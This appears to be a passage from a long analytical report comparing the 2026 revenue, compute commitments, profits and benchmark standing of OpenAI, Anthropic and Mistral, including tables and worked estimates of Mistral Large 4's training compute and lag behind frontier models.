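
*2b + 1.2c = 10*

These equations have one solution:

| OpenAI revenue, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $2.45 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Consumers | $4.25 billion | $5.1 billion |

Friar's figures are therefore consistent, and they imply that consumers still brought in more than 60% of revenue in the spring and that businesses accounted for about three quarters of the summer's growth. Six days before Friar spoke, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses already brought in more than half of revenue. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributed this to coding agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the product ChatGPT Work, and noted that OpenAI had not expected businesses' share to pass half until the end of the year.

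OpenAI has more than 100 million consumer subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, so about one user in twelve pays. Consumer revenue of $5.1 billion a quarter is about $17 a month per subscriber, or somewhat less after subtracting advertising. Free users use compute and bring in only advertising revenue. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted its staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users.

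### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic's filing groups its larger customers by how much revenue each generated in the twelve months to the end of September 2026. EconoTimes reported more than 11,900 customers at $100,000 or above, of which more than 1,900 reached $1 million and about 250 reached $10 million. Multiplying the number of customers in each band by the lowest amount that qualifies gives the least they can have paid:

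| Revenue per customer over 12 months | Customers | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | about 250 | $2.5 billion |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $1.65 billion |
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $1 billion |
| All three bands | about 11,900 | $5.15 billion |

Anthropic's 250 largest customers alone paid it at least $2.5 billion, more than twice the run rate Mistral hopes to reach in December. The comparison understates the gap, because the $2.5 billion is the total for a full year in which Anthropic's sales were much lower at the start than at the end.

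The true totals must be far higher. Anthropic booked about $35 billion in those twelve months, and the minimums add up to only 15% of that. The rest came from large customers who paid more than the minimum for their band, and from smaller companies and individual subscribers. The bands do not show how much came from each group.

In June, Patience put enterprises' share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gave the same figure. At the run rate of $47 billion that Anthropic had reached by late May, the remaining fifth was worth about $9 billion a year, or about nine times Mistral's target. None of that $9 billion comes from advertising, and Rijo reported that Anthropic has no plans to sell any.

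Much of the enterprise revenue comes from pay-per-use access. The customer's software sends requests to a model, and Anthropic charges for each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, that the model reads or writes. Morningstar's interviewee called this revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". It can rise quickly. According to Patience, the number of customers spending at an annual rate above $1 million rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 in early April. It also depends on how much each task costs the customer. According to Anthropic's IPO filing, a task costs 40% less on Claude Opus 5.5 than on its predecessor, Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026), so a customer who moved all its work to the newer model would have to run two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before.

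Writing software is the best-documented of these uses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February, about 18% of the company's total. That excludes developers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Anthropic's enterprise subscription for work other than coding, according to Rijo. A company with only such users would need more than 11,000 of them to spend $10 million a year, so many of the 250 largest customers are probably paying for coding or for their own products that run on Claude.

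### How Mistral earns money from models it gives away

Anyone can download some of Mistral's models and run them without paying the company, so its revenue depends on customers who need more than the weights.

One such need is hardware. In October 2026 Mistral presented Large 4, a model with about 1,000 billion parameters, and promised to publish its weights three weeks later. FrenchWeb explained that only 49 billion parameters are active for each token, which reduces calculation, but the machine still has to hold all 1,000 billion in memory. At one byte per parameter, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes, so a customer needs at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the model. Many organisations would rather pay Mistral per token to run it for them, but other hosting companies can offer the same open model, which limits what Mistral can charge.

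Organisations that own suitable machines often want help using them. Mensch says Mistral earns its money mainly by installing its models and its AI agent platform on customers' own infrastructure, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). Customers pay for software, support and the work of Mistral's engineers. Mistral's Forge lets companies train a custom model on their own data. A bank, for example, can adapt a model to its internal documents without sending them to an outside supplier. Mistral has also published the weights of some models for research only and charged companies for a commercial licence.

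Subscriptions make up a smaller part of Mistral's revenue. Its assistant, Vibe (formerly Le Chat), is much less well known than ChatGPT, 24matins wrote. Mistral also sells a version for programmers.

Because Mistral sells this way, its revenue understates how much its models are used. Free downloads add nothing to revenue. Customers who pay Mistral but run the model on their own machines pay other suppliers for chips and electricity, whereas Anthropic's price per token covers both. Suppose a company spends $100 on Claude, of which $50 covers computing. With Mistral it might pay $50 for software and $50 to a hardware supplier, and only the first $50 would count as Mistral's revenue. Even if this halved all of Mistral's sales, and its $1 billion target were doubled to compensate, OpenAI's revenue would still be 25 times as large and Anthropic's 40 times.

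Free weights also do little to set Mistral apart, because the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish theirs too. Mistral can instead charge for installing, adapting and maintaining the model as a European supplier.

### Large companies and governments

In September 2026 Mistral AI said it supported more than 125 large companies and operated in 20 countries. It named the aircraft maker Airbus, ASML and the British bank HSBC, and its website also features the carmaker BMW and the French shipping group CMA CGM. All five are based in Europe, which suggests that Mistral earns much of its revenue there, but the announcement included no breakdown by region, product or type of customer. Companies choose their best-known clients for such lists, so these five may not be typical of Mistral's customers.

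If these 125 companies provided the whole $1 billion target, they would each pay an average of $8 million a year. The real average must be lower, because governments, smaller companies and subscribers pay too. Anthropic has 15 times as many customers paying at least $1 million as Mistral has large corporate customers in total. Mistral's shortfall therefore comes mostly from having fewer big customers, and much less from what each one spends.

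In April 2025 CMA CGM announced that it would spend €100 million with Mistral over five years, or €20 million a year. Mistral would need about 40 contracts of that size to reach $1 billion in annual revenue. ASML is both a customer and one of Mistral's largest investors. Its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of a customer with no stake, because an investor gains when the company it part-owns reports higher sales.

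Governments are natural customers for software that runs on machines they control. Mistral has a programme for public services called AI for Citizens, and its best-known public customer is the French armed forces ministry. Their January framework agreement only sets the terms on which the ministry can place orders. Mistral earns revenue from the orders themselves, so the agreement gives little indication of how much the ministry will spend.

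European law limits how far public buyers can favour Mistral, despite its political support. The main EU directive on public contracts, from 2014, requires buyers to treat bidders equally, and the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement extends this protection to American suppliers for the contracts it covers. American companies can also bid through European subsidiaries. Governments are much freer to choose a national supplier in defence, so the French military agreement is a poor guide to what a health service or tax office can do.

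The European Commission wants to revise the directive so that public buyers can prefer European products in certain strategic sectors. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised this in July 2024, and the Commission later planned a proposal for 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to any revision, which usually takes more than a year, so it could hardly have added to Mistral's sales in 2026. Under the 2014 rules, a buyer can still set conditions that serve a real need and apply to every bidder. A requirement to run the model on the buyer's own machines would help Mistral, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, but it would equally help a consultancy that offered to install a Chinese open-weight model.

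### Renting out computing capacity

Mistral's newest source of revenue is selling computing capacity, which does not depend on its models. In July 2026 Microsoft committed to buy billions of dollars' worth of capacity from Mistral. The Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini and ASML have also bought capacity, in what Mistral calls European Compute Units.

Such deals can change Mistral's revenue quickly. For example, a $2 billion commitment over five years would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire run rate in February. Mistral would count the money as revenue only as it supplied the capacity, so a contract from July might add little in 2026.

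Mistral keeps less of each euro from chip rentals than of each euro from model sales, because more of it goes on costs. When a customer runs a model on its own machines, the additional copy costs Mistral almost nothing apart from support. When a customer rents chips, Mistral pays for the chips, the building, the electricity and often loan interest. If these costs took €80 of every €100 in rent, and support took €20 of every €100 in licence fees, Mistral would need €1 billion in rentals to have €200 million left for research and other spending, but only €250 million in licences. Pay-per-use access falls between the two, since Mistral supplies both the model and the machine.

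Rental income is also poor evidence that customers want Mistral's models. Microsoft can use the capacity for any model it likes, including OpenAI's.

One advantage of the business is that multi-year contracts bring steadier revenue than pay-per-use sales, which customers can cut at any time. Another, FrenchWeb argued, is that training its own models gives Mistral direct experience of what its compute customers need. In the same article, FrenchWeb warned that combining research, infrastructure and applications could leave a fairly small company with the difficulties of all three.

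### Why the American companies sell so much more

Consumers account for about half of OpenAI's revenue but much less of Anthropic's. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cited a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and only 5.4% would use Claude. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in revenue. Without consumer sales, OpenAI would have a run rate of about $25 billion, 25 times Mistral's target, so weakness with consumers is not Mistral's main problem.

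Coding agents explain more of Anthropic's lead. An agent fixing a program reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again, and the customer pays for the tokens at every step, whereas a chatbot answers a question once. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed Anthropic's growth to business demand for coding and, more recently, to its cybersecurity model Mythos. Mistral also sells a coding agent, but customers have to prefer it for Mistral to see similar growth.

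That preference depends heavily on model quality, and American sales in 2026 followed quality closely. 吕 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* that OpenAI trailed Anthropic among businesses in the first half of the year and recovered after it released GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same months, and Mowshowitz says users disliked several versions of its Opus model during that time. OpenAI's revenue then stalled after the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Some of these releases coincided with new products and price cuts, so the timing can't show how much of the change was due to quality, but it does suggest that business customers move their spending within months.

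Mistral is badly placed in such a market. Mensch accepts that it does not yet have the best language models, though he says the gap is narrowing. In June, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* judged that Mistral was clearly behind, and more so since the release of Mythos. Developpez.com's *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* blamed the lag on a shortage of compute and funding, so weak sales may be a cause of it as well as a result.

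Cloud distribution seems to multiply existing demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, so companies can add Claude to their existing cloud bills. Friar said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had held it back from similar deals. She said Anthropic's success had shown her how powerful such deals were, and that she expected them to help OpenAI considerably in 2027. Microsoft also sells Mistral's models through Azure, but Mistral's sales have remained small.

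Mistral's European home market is a less convincing explanation. American developers also sell in Europe, and a company with $1 billion in revenue is far from exhausting demand on a continent that buys most of its digital services from abroad. At Station F, a large start-up campus in Paris, Claude is reportedly more popular than Mistral's models. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that Mistral has a problem with market share even in its home city.

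Mistral's later start matters more than any of its disadvantages at home. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023 and had a run rate of $1 billion 21 months later. Mistral opened its paid service in December 2023 and had a run rate of about $360 million after 21 months, a little over a third of Anthropic's. After 33 months, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion. Mistral reached 33 months in September 2026, when its run rate would have been about $780 million if it was growing steadily towards its target. Comparing the two companies at the same age reduces Anthropic's lead from about 80 times to about 12 times.

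## How revenue and investment pay for computing capacity

Anthropic's revenue now covers its day-to-day computing costs. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its spending. Mistral's revenue would not cover this year's chips even if the company had no other costs. Investors and lenders make up the difference, and they watch sales growth closely.

### From sales to compute and back

A developer has to pay for compute before it has a model to sell. It trains the first model with investors' money and sells access to it. If sales grow, investors and lenders will pay for more compute, which the developer uses to serve more customers and train a better model. In any year:

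*compute spending = customers' payments − other costs + money from investors and lenders*

The last item includes cash left over from earlier years.

OpenAI's computing capacity and sales grew together from 2023 to 2025, according to figures its CFO, Sarah Friar, published in January 2026. Capacity, which the industry measures in electrical power because chips differ, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to about $20 billion, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years. The figures don't prove that compute creates sales, because OpenAI may have bought some of it for customers who were already waiting. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's spending accelerated and its run rate stayed at about $50 billion.

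Investors seem to value Mistral's sales at least as highly as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In September they valued Mistral at about 25 times the run rate it hopes to reach in December. OpenAI was also valued at 25 times its latest run rate in early November, and Anthropic at less than 19 times its latest run rate at its offer price. Mistral raises less because it is a smaller business. Its €3 billion round gave the new investors about a seventh of the company, while a seventh of Anthropic at the offer price would have cost more than $200 billion.

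### Profits and losses

For the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported an adjusted profit, an operating loss and a very large net loss.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |
| Net result | −$23.3 billion | – |

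The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. According to Rijo, $5 billion of spending on short-term compute then turned that profit into a loss.

Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes shares given to staff and non-cash charitable contributions, including about $2 billion in donation-matching charges, according to Sacra. The adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin, so the excluded costs were roughly $3.1 billion. Staff shares use no cash, but they reduce the other owners' stakes, so the operating loss is the fuller measure.

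Most of the net loss, about $21.9 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from running the business. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so does the right to exchange, and accounting rules require the company to record that increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes most of Anthropic's $80 billion net loss in the first half of the year to the same effect, caused by a rise in its valuation.

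OpenAI's adjusted loss also excludes shares given to staff, which cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss Dina (2026) cites from the Financial Times in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI therefore lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents.

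OpenAI and Anthropic lost similar amounts per dollar of revenue in 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $1.60 per dollar, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, or about $1.75 per dollar. OpenAI's operating loss is a safer figure to use than its net loss, because reports of the net loss conflict. Cape Fear Advisors gives $60.4 billion, while Zitron (2026), who obtained the accounts, gives about $38.5 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

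Mistral has disclosed no comparable profit or loss.

### Where the cash comes from

Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using a net $2 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to Sacra. The company still raised $65 billion in late May, which left it with $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and another $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A $26 billion private placement accompanied the offering. Anthropic should therefore have well over $200 billion, which it needs mainly for computing capacity it has agreed to buy in future years.

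OpenAI needs outside money to pay its current bills. It expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). With revenue of about $35 billion, it is spending roughly $80 billion, about 44% of which comes from customers.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which The Information noted was about 80% above the earlier forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. In June it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so much of the 2026 increase may be spending that OpenAI brought forward. However, the new forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion.

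OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, after burning $3.7 billion in the first quarter. If it burns the other $41 billion by December, about $32 billion will remain, plus whatever it has raised since March. That would not cover 2027. OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December and had given investors more time. The $11 billion it reportedly raised in early November at the same valuation was probably part of that round. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies, Dina reported.

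### Mistral's data centres

Mistral planned to spend about €1 billion on chips and infrastructure in 2026. If its run rate grows steadily to $1 billion, it will book only about €530 million in revenue for the year. Even if Mistral spent all of it on chips and infrastructure, it would need other funding for nearly half the budget.

Mistral pays for some of its computing capacity with debt. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from a group of banks to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It put the site's capacity at 44 megawatts and said it wanted 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Part of the increase should come from Sweden, where Mistral is investing €1.2 billion in data centres that it plans to open in 2027.

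The 200-megawatt target looks expensive for a company of Mistral's size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the Swedish investment would pay for 24 to 29 megawatts, and 200 megawatts would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. The March loan and the September share sale together raised about $4.4 billion. Renting the buildings would not help much, because chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. Mistral will probably need more loans, more share sales or partners that own the chips. Microsoft's promise to buy billions of dollars' worth of capacity could help Mistral borrow, since lenders prefer borrowers whose future income is under contract.

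If Mistral earned as much per gigawatt as OpenAI did in 2025, 44 megawatts of computing capacity would support a revenue run rate of about $440 million, and 200 megawatts would support about $2 billion. Mistral may earn more than that because some of its customers run its models on their own machines.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion at the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and supporting infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion is due within 12 months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

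Some of these contracts have minimum-purchase or "take-or-pay" terms, so Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it does not use it. In the first version of the filing, Tully counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion, of which about $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable.

Many of the businesses that pay Anthropic by use can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had not yet booked, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion that it must pay in one year. Anthropic has begun offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

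OpenAI's latest known commitments date from the end of 2025, when it had agreed to buy an estimated $665 billion of capacity from cloud providers by 2030, most of it not on its balance sheet, according to 龙. Spread evenly, that is $133 billion a year, almost four times its expected revenue for 2026. A July presentation projected $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, including spending that OpenAI has not yet contracted for. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared this projection with the roughly $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February. That target was lower than the estimated $665 billion OpenAI had already committed to, so either those two figures cover different things or OpenAI expected to renegotiate some contracts.

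The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion over those years, down from the $305 billion projected in May, even though planned compute spending had risen. Stan explained that partners finance much of the construction. A cloud company can borrow to build a data centre because OpenAI has promised to rent it, and OpenAI then pays over several years. The partners' lenders are therefore also relying on OpenAI's future sales.

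### One year of spending compared

The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes over 12 months is almost 60 times Mistral's €1 billion budget for 2026, but these are different kinds of spending. Mistral's budget is capital expenditure on chips and buildings that it can use for years. Most of Anthropic's commitments are rent for other companies' equipment, so after paying a year's rent, Anthropic still has its models and customers but owns none of that equipment.

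If Mistral's purchases last five years, they cost it about $240 million a year, and Anthropic's commitments are nearly 300 times that. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Mistral's electricity, rented capacity and earlier chip purchases. For capital expenditure alone, Mistral's figure is higher. Anthropic spent only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 40% of Mistral's budget for the whole year. Anthropic's capital expenditure is likely to grow because it has started buying chips for data centres that other companies operate.

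Anthropic's actual compute expense is a better basis for comparison, since it covers capacity the company has already used. It was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, about eight times what Mistral planned to invest in the whole year.

### If sales slow down

Excluding compute and the items it leaves out of its adjusted profit, Anthropic's costs were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Adding the $70.7 billion gives $89 billion, about 10% more than its October run rate. This estimate is rough because some of the commitments are for equipment whose cost Anthropic will record over several years, and it may rent more capacity than it has committed to.

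If Anthropic's revenue fell by a quarter, to about $61 billion a year, it would be $28 billion a year short of covering its bills. Its cash could cover that gap for several years if its bills stayed the same, but they will rise. Its commitments average $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, well above its present run rate. Several years of slow growth would therefore harm Anthropic much more than a single bad year.

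Dario Amodei has said that buying too little computing capacity would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans for a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic had too little capacity in the third quarter, and the $5 billion of short-term compute it bought was more expensive than its usual supply. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

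OpenAI has less room for error. Its forecasts for 2027 imply spending of about $145 billion and revenue of $105 billion. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion and it didn't cut spending, it would burn $95 billion. It could cut research and hiring, but its contracts with cloud providers would be much harder to reduce.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is weaker evidence of this danger than it may appear. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic had larger commitments than OpenAI's last known total, yet it completed the biggest share sale in history that week. OpenAI had to scale back its funding round, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion.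 Part of the contrast arises because a public offering reaches many more buyers than a private round, but investors also became more selective and seem to have favoured the company with faster growth and smaller losses. OpenAI's run rate is better evidence of the danger of fixed commitments, because it stayed flat while the company's spending kept rising.

### Whether Mistral risks less

Mistral risks far less money than its rivals, but not obviously less in proportion to its sales. Its March loan and the Swedish investment total about $2.3 billion, which is 2.3 times the run rate it hopes to reach in December but almost six times the $400 million run rate it last confirmed. Anthropic's non-cancellable contracts were a little over five times its October run rate.

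Mistral's cash makes it safer than that comparison suggests. The €3 billion from September would pay for both projects with more than $1 billion to spare, whereas Anthropic's cash would cover only about half of its non-cancellable contracts. Mistral may owe more than the cost of the two projects, since it has not published a total for its leases.

Owning chips also exposes Mistral to the risk of falling rental rates. In December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and declining rates. Lower rates help a developer that needs more capacity, but they reduce what Mistral can charge its compute customers, and Mistral still has to repay the banks.

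Mistral's smaller budget limits what it can attempt, although much of the American companies' spending goes to serving customers rather than building better models. Kahn put Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, out of about $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure. His figure of $9.7 billion for research computing exceeds that total, so it probably includes other research costs. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the total leaves about $6.5 billion, most of it presumably for research and training. That six-month sum is more than five times what Mistral planned to invest in all its infrastructure in a year.

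## Whether lower revenue has meant weaker models in Europe

Mistral's best model scores less than half as high as the best American models on a widely used independent index. Low revenue only partly explains the gap, because Chinese developers that earned far less than Mistral in 2025 have built better models. A developer seems able to get within months of the frontier without large sales if investors or a parent company pay for the research, though leading the field costs much more.

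### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, counts 4 of 128 experts per token, plus one that every token passes through. The model therefore uses only 49 billion parameters per token, out of a total Mistral gives as 1.05 trillion.

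Large 4's licence lets anyone download, change and use the model commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to sell access to it as a service. Rival hosting companies therefore need Mistral's permission to offer the model at a lower price than Mistral does, which they wouldn't need for a model under a freer licence.

Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. That took about two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. These figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations:

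*compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

*3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵*

The 35% is an assumption, though a typical one, and the total could be almost twice as high if Mistral used lower-precision arithmetic. Meta disclosed 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Mistral's late-2026 flagship therefore probably used less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, and perhaps a thirtieth as much as Grok 4.

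The cost of the final training run almost certainly did not hold Mistral back. Two months on 3,800 chips is 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $22 million at an assumed rent of $4 an hour. That is less than 1% of what Mistral raised in September. The full cost of Large 4 was surely much higher, because most of a developer's research compute goes on experiments, abandoned runs and later training. The run must have started by early August, before the September money arrived, and it used just over a quarter as many chips as Mistral borrowed money to buy in March. Mistral can therefore afford a much larger run next time.

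### Scores beside American and Chinese models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from several tests of coding, reasoning and office work into an Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (商傳媒, 2026) reported that the preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38, ranking 64th of 225 models and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, but placed it behind open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

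On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. The table shows scores before and after the change.

| Model | Developer | Index until 27 October | New index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 53 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 53 | – |
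| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | – | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | – | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 38 (preview) | 26 |

The older scores for the American models and Kimi come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and most of the newer ones come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models.

Large 4's score fell by a third when the tests changed, while Opus 5.5's did not fall. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated news summary, reported that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Its figure of 25 for the Large 4 preview matches Artificial Analysis's. These models may have learned the public tests, deliberately or not. The new tests may also cover more of what the open models do badly. Either way, the October scores made Large 4 look closer to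 the frontier than it does now.

Mistral's own benchmark results are more flattering, partly because they leave out stronger models. When Mistral published the weights of Large 4, it reported that the model led all open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks that programmers do by typing commands. Large 4 scored 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 40%. Six days later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Test results also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools, so small differences between companies' figures mean little, but a difference of 25 points is probably meaningful.

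Mistral also commissioned blind comparisons of code. Graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of comparisons, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

Large 4 performs best in cybersecurity. It scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse the task, so the result partly reflects what their developers allow, as Maier pointed out. On the wider cybersecurity index that includes this test, Large 4 scored 51%, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56% and 57%.

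### Mensch's claim about catching up

Two days after the launch, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral was only a few months away from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Predicting that the gap will close is a bolder claim than saying Mistral is a few months behind, because a company can stay five months behind for years.

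*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a method for estimating how far an open-weight model is behind closed models. It takes the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that score on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5, which reached that score on 9 June.

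Raschka did not include Large 4, and it does not appear among the twelve models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, the lowest of which scores 318. Its position can still be inferred from the models that have scores on both indexes:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 341 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 324 |
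| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 323 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 321 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | about 317 (estimate) |

Among the models closest to Large 4, one point on the first index corresponds to about one point on the second, so Large 4 would score about 317 on the second. That is consistent with its absence from a list whose lowest score is 318.

The best closed models gained about 5 points a month between June and September. If they had improved at the same pace in the spring, they would have passed 317 in early May, which would put Large 4 about five months behind at its launch and seven months behind by 3 December. Artificial Analysis' current score for Kimi is 4 points higher than the one Raschka used, and adjusting for this adds most of a month to the gap. It is safer to say that any model below 323 was at least four months behind on 6 October and six months behind in December.

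So "a few months behind" would have been a fair, if generous, description in October. Catching up in a few months is much less likely. By December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368, about 50 points above the estimate for Large 4. The frontier took about half a year to rise from 323 to 368, so at that pace Mistral would need more than six months to catch up, even if its rivals made no progress.

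Mensch does have evidence that Mistral is improving rapidly. Its next-best model family, Medium 3.5, scores only 5 on the new Intelligence Index, so Large 4 cut the gap to Claude Opus 5.5 from 53 points to 32 in one release. Further training in October raised Large 4's Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41% in three weeks, though its overall index score rose by only one point. Some of this progress was easier because a company that starts far behind can copy published methods and buy more chips.

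### Chinese developers with less revenue

If revenue determined model quality, Mistral should have been ahead of Z.ai and MiniMax. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, which show how small they were in 2025:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | As a yearly rate | Research spending in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in six months | about $53 million | about $220 million |
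| MiniMax | $53 million in nine months | about $71 million | about $180 million |
| Mistral | – | about $360 million in September | – |

Mistral's revenue was running at about seven times Z.ai's and five times MiniMax's. Recurring revenue is a looser measure than booked revenue, but that would explain little of a gap this large. Yet Chinese laboratories held all top ten places in Artificial Analysis's (2026) ranking of open-weight models on 30 April. The two highest-ranked models from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

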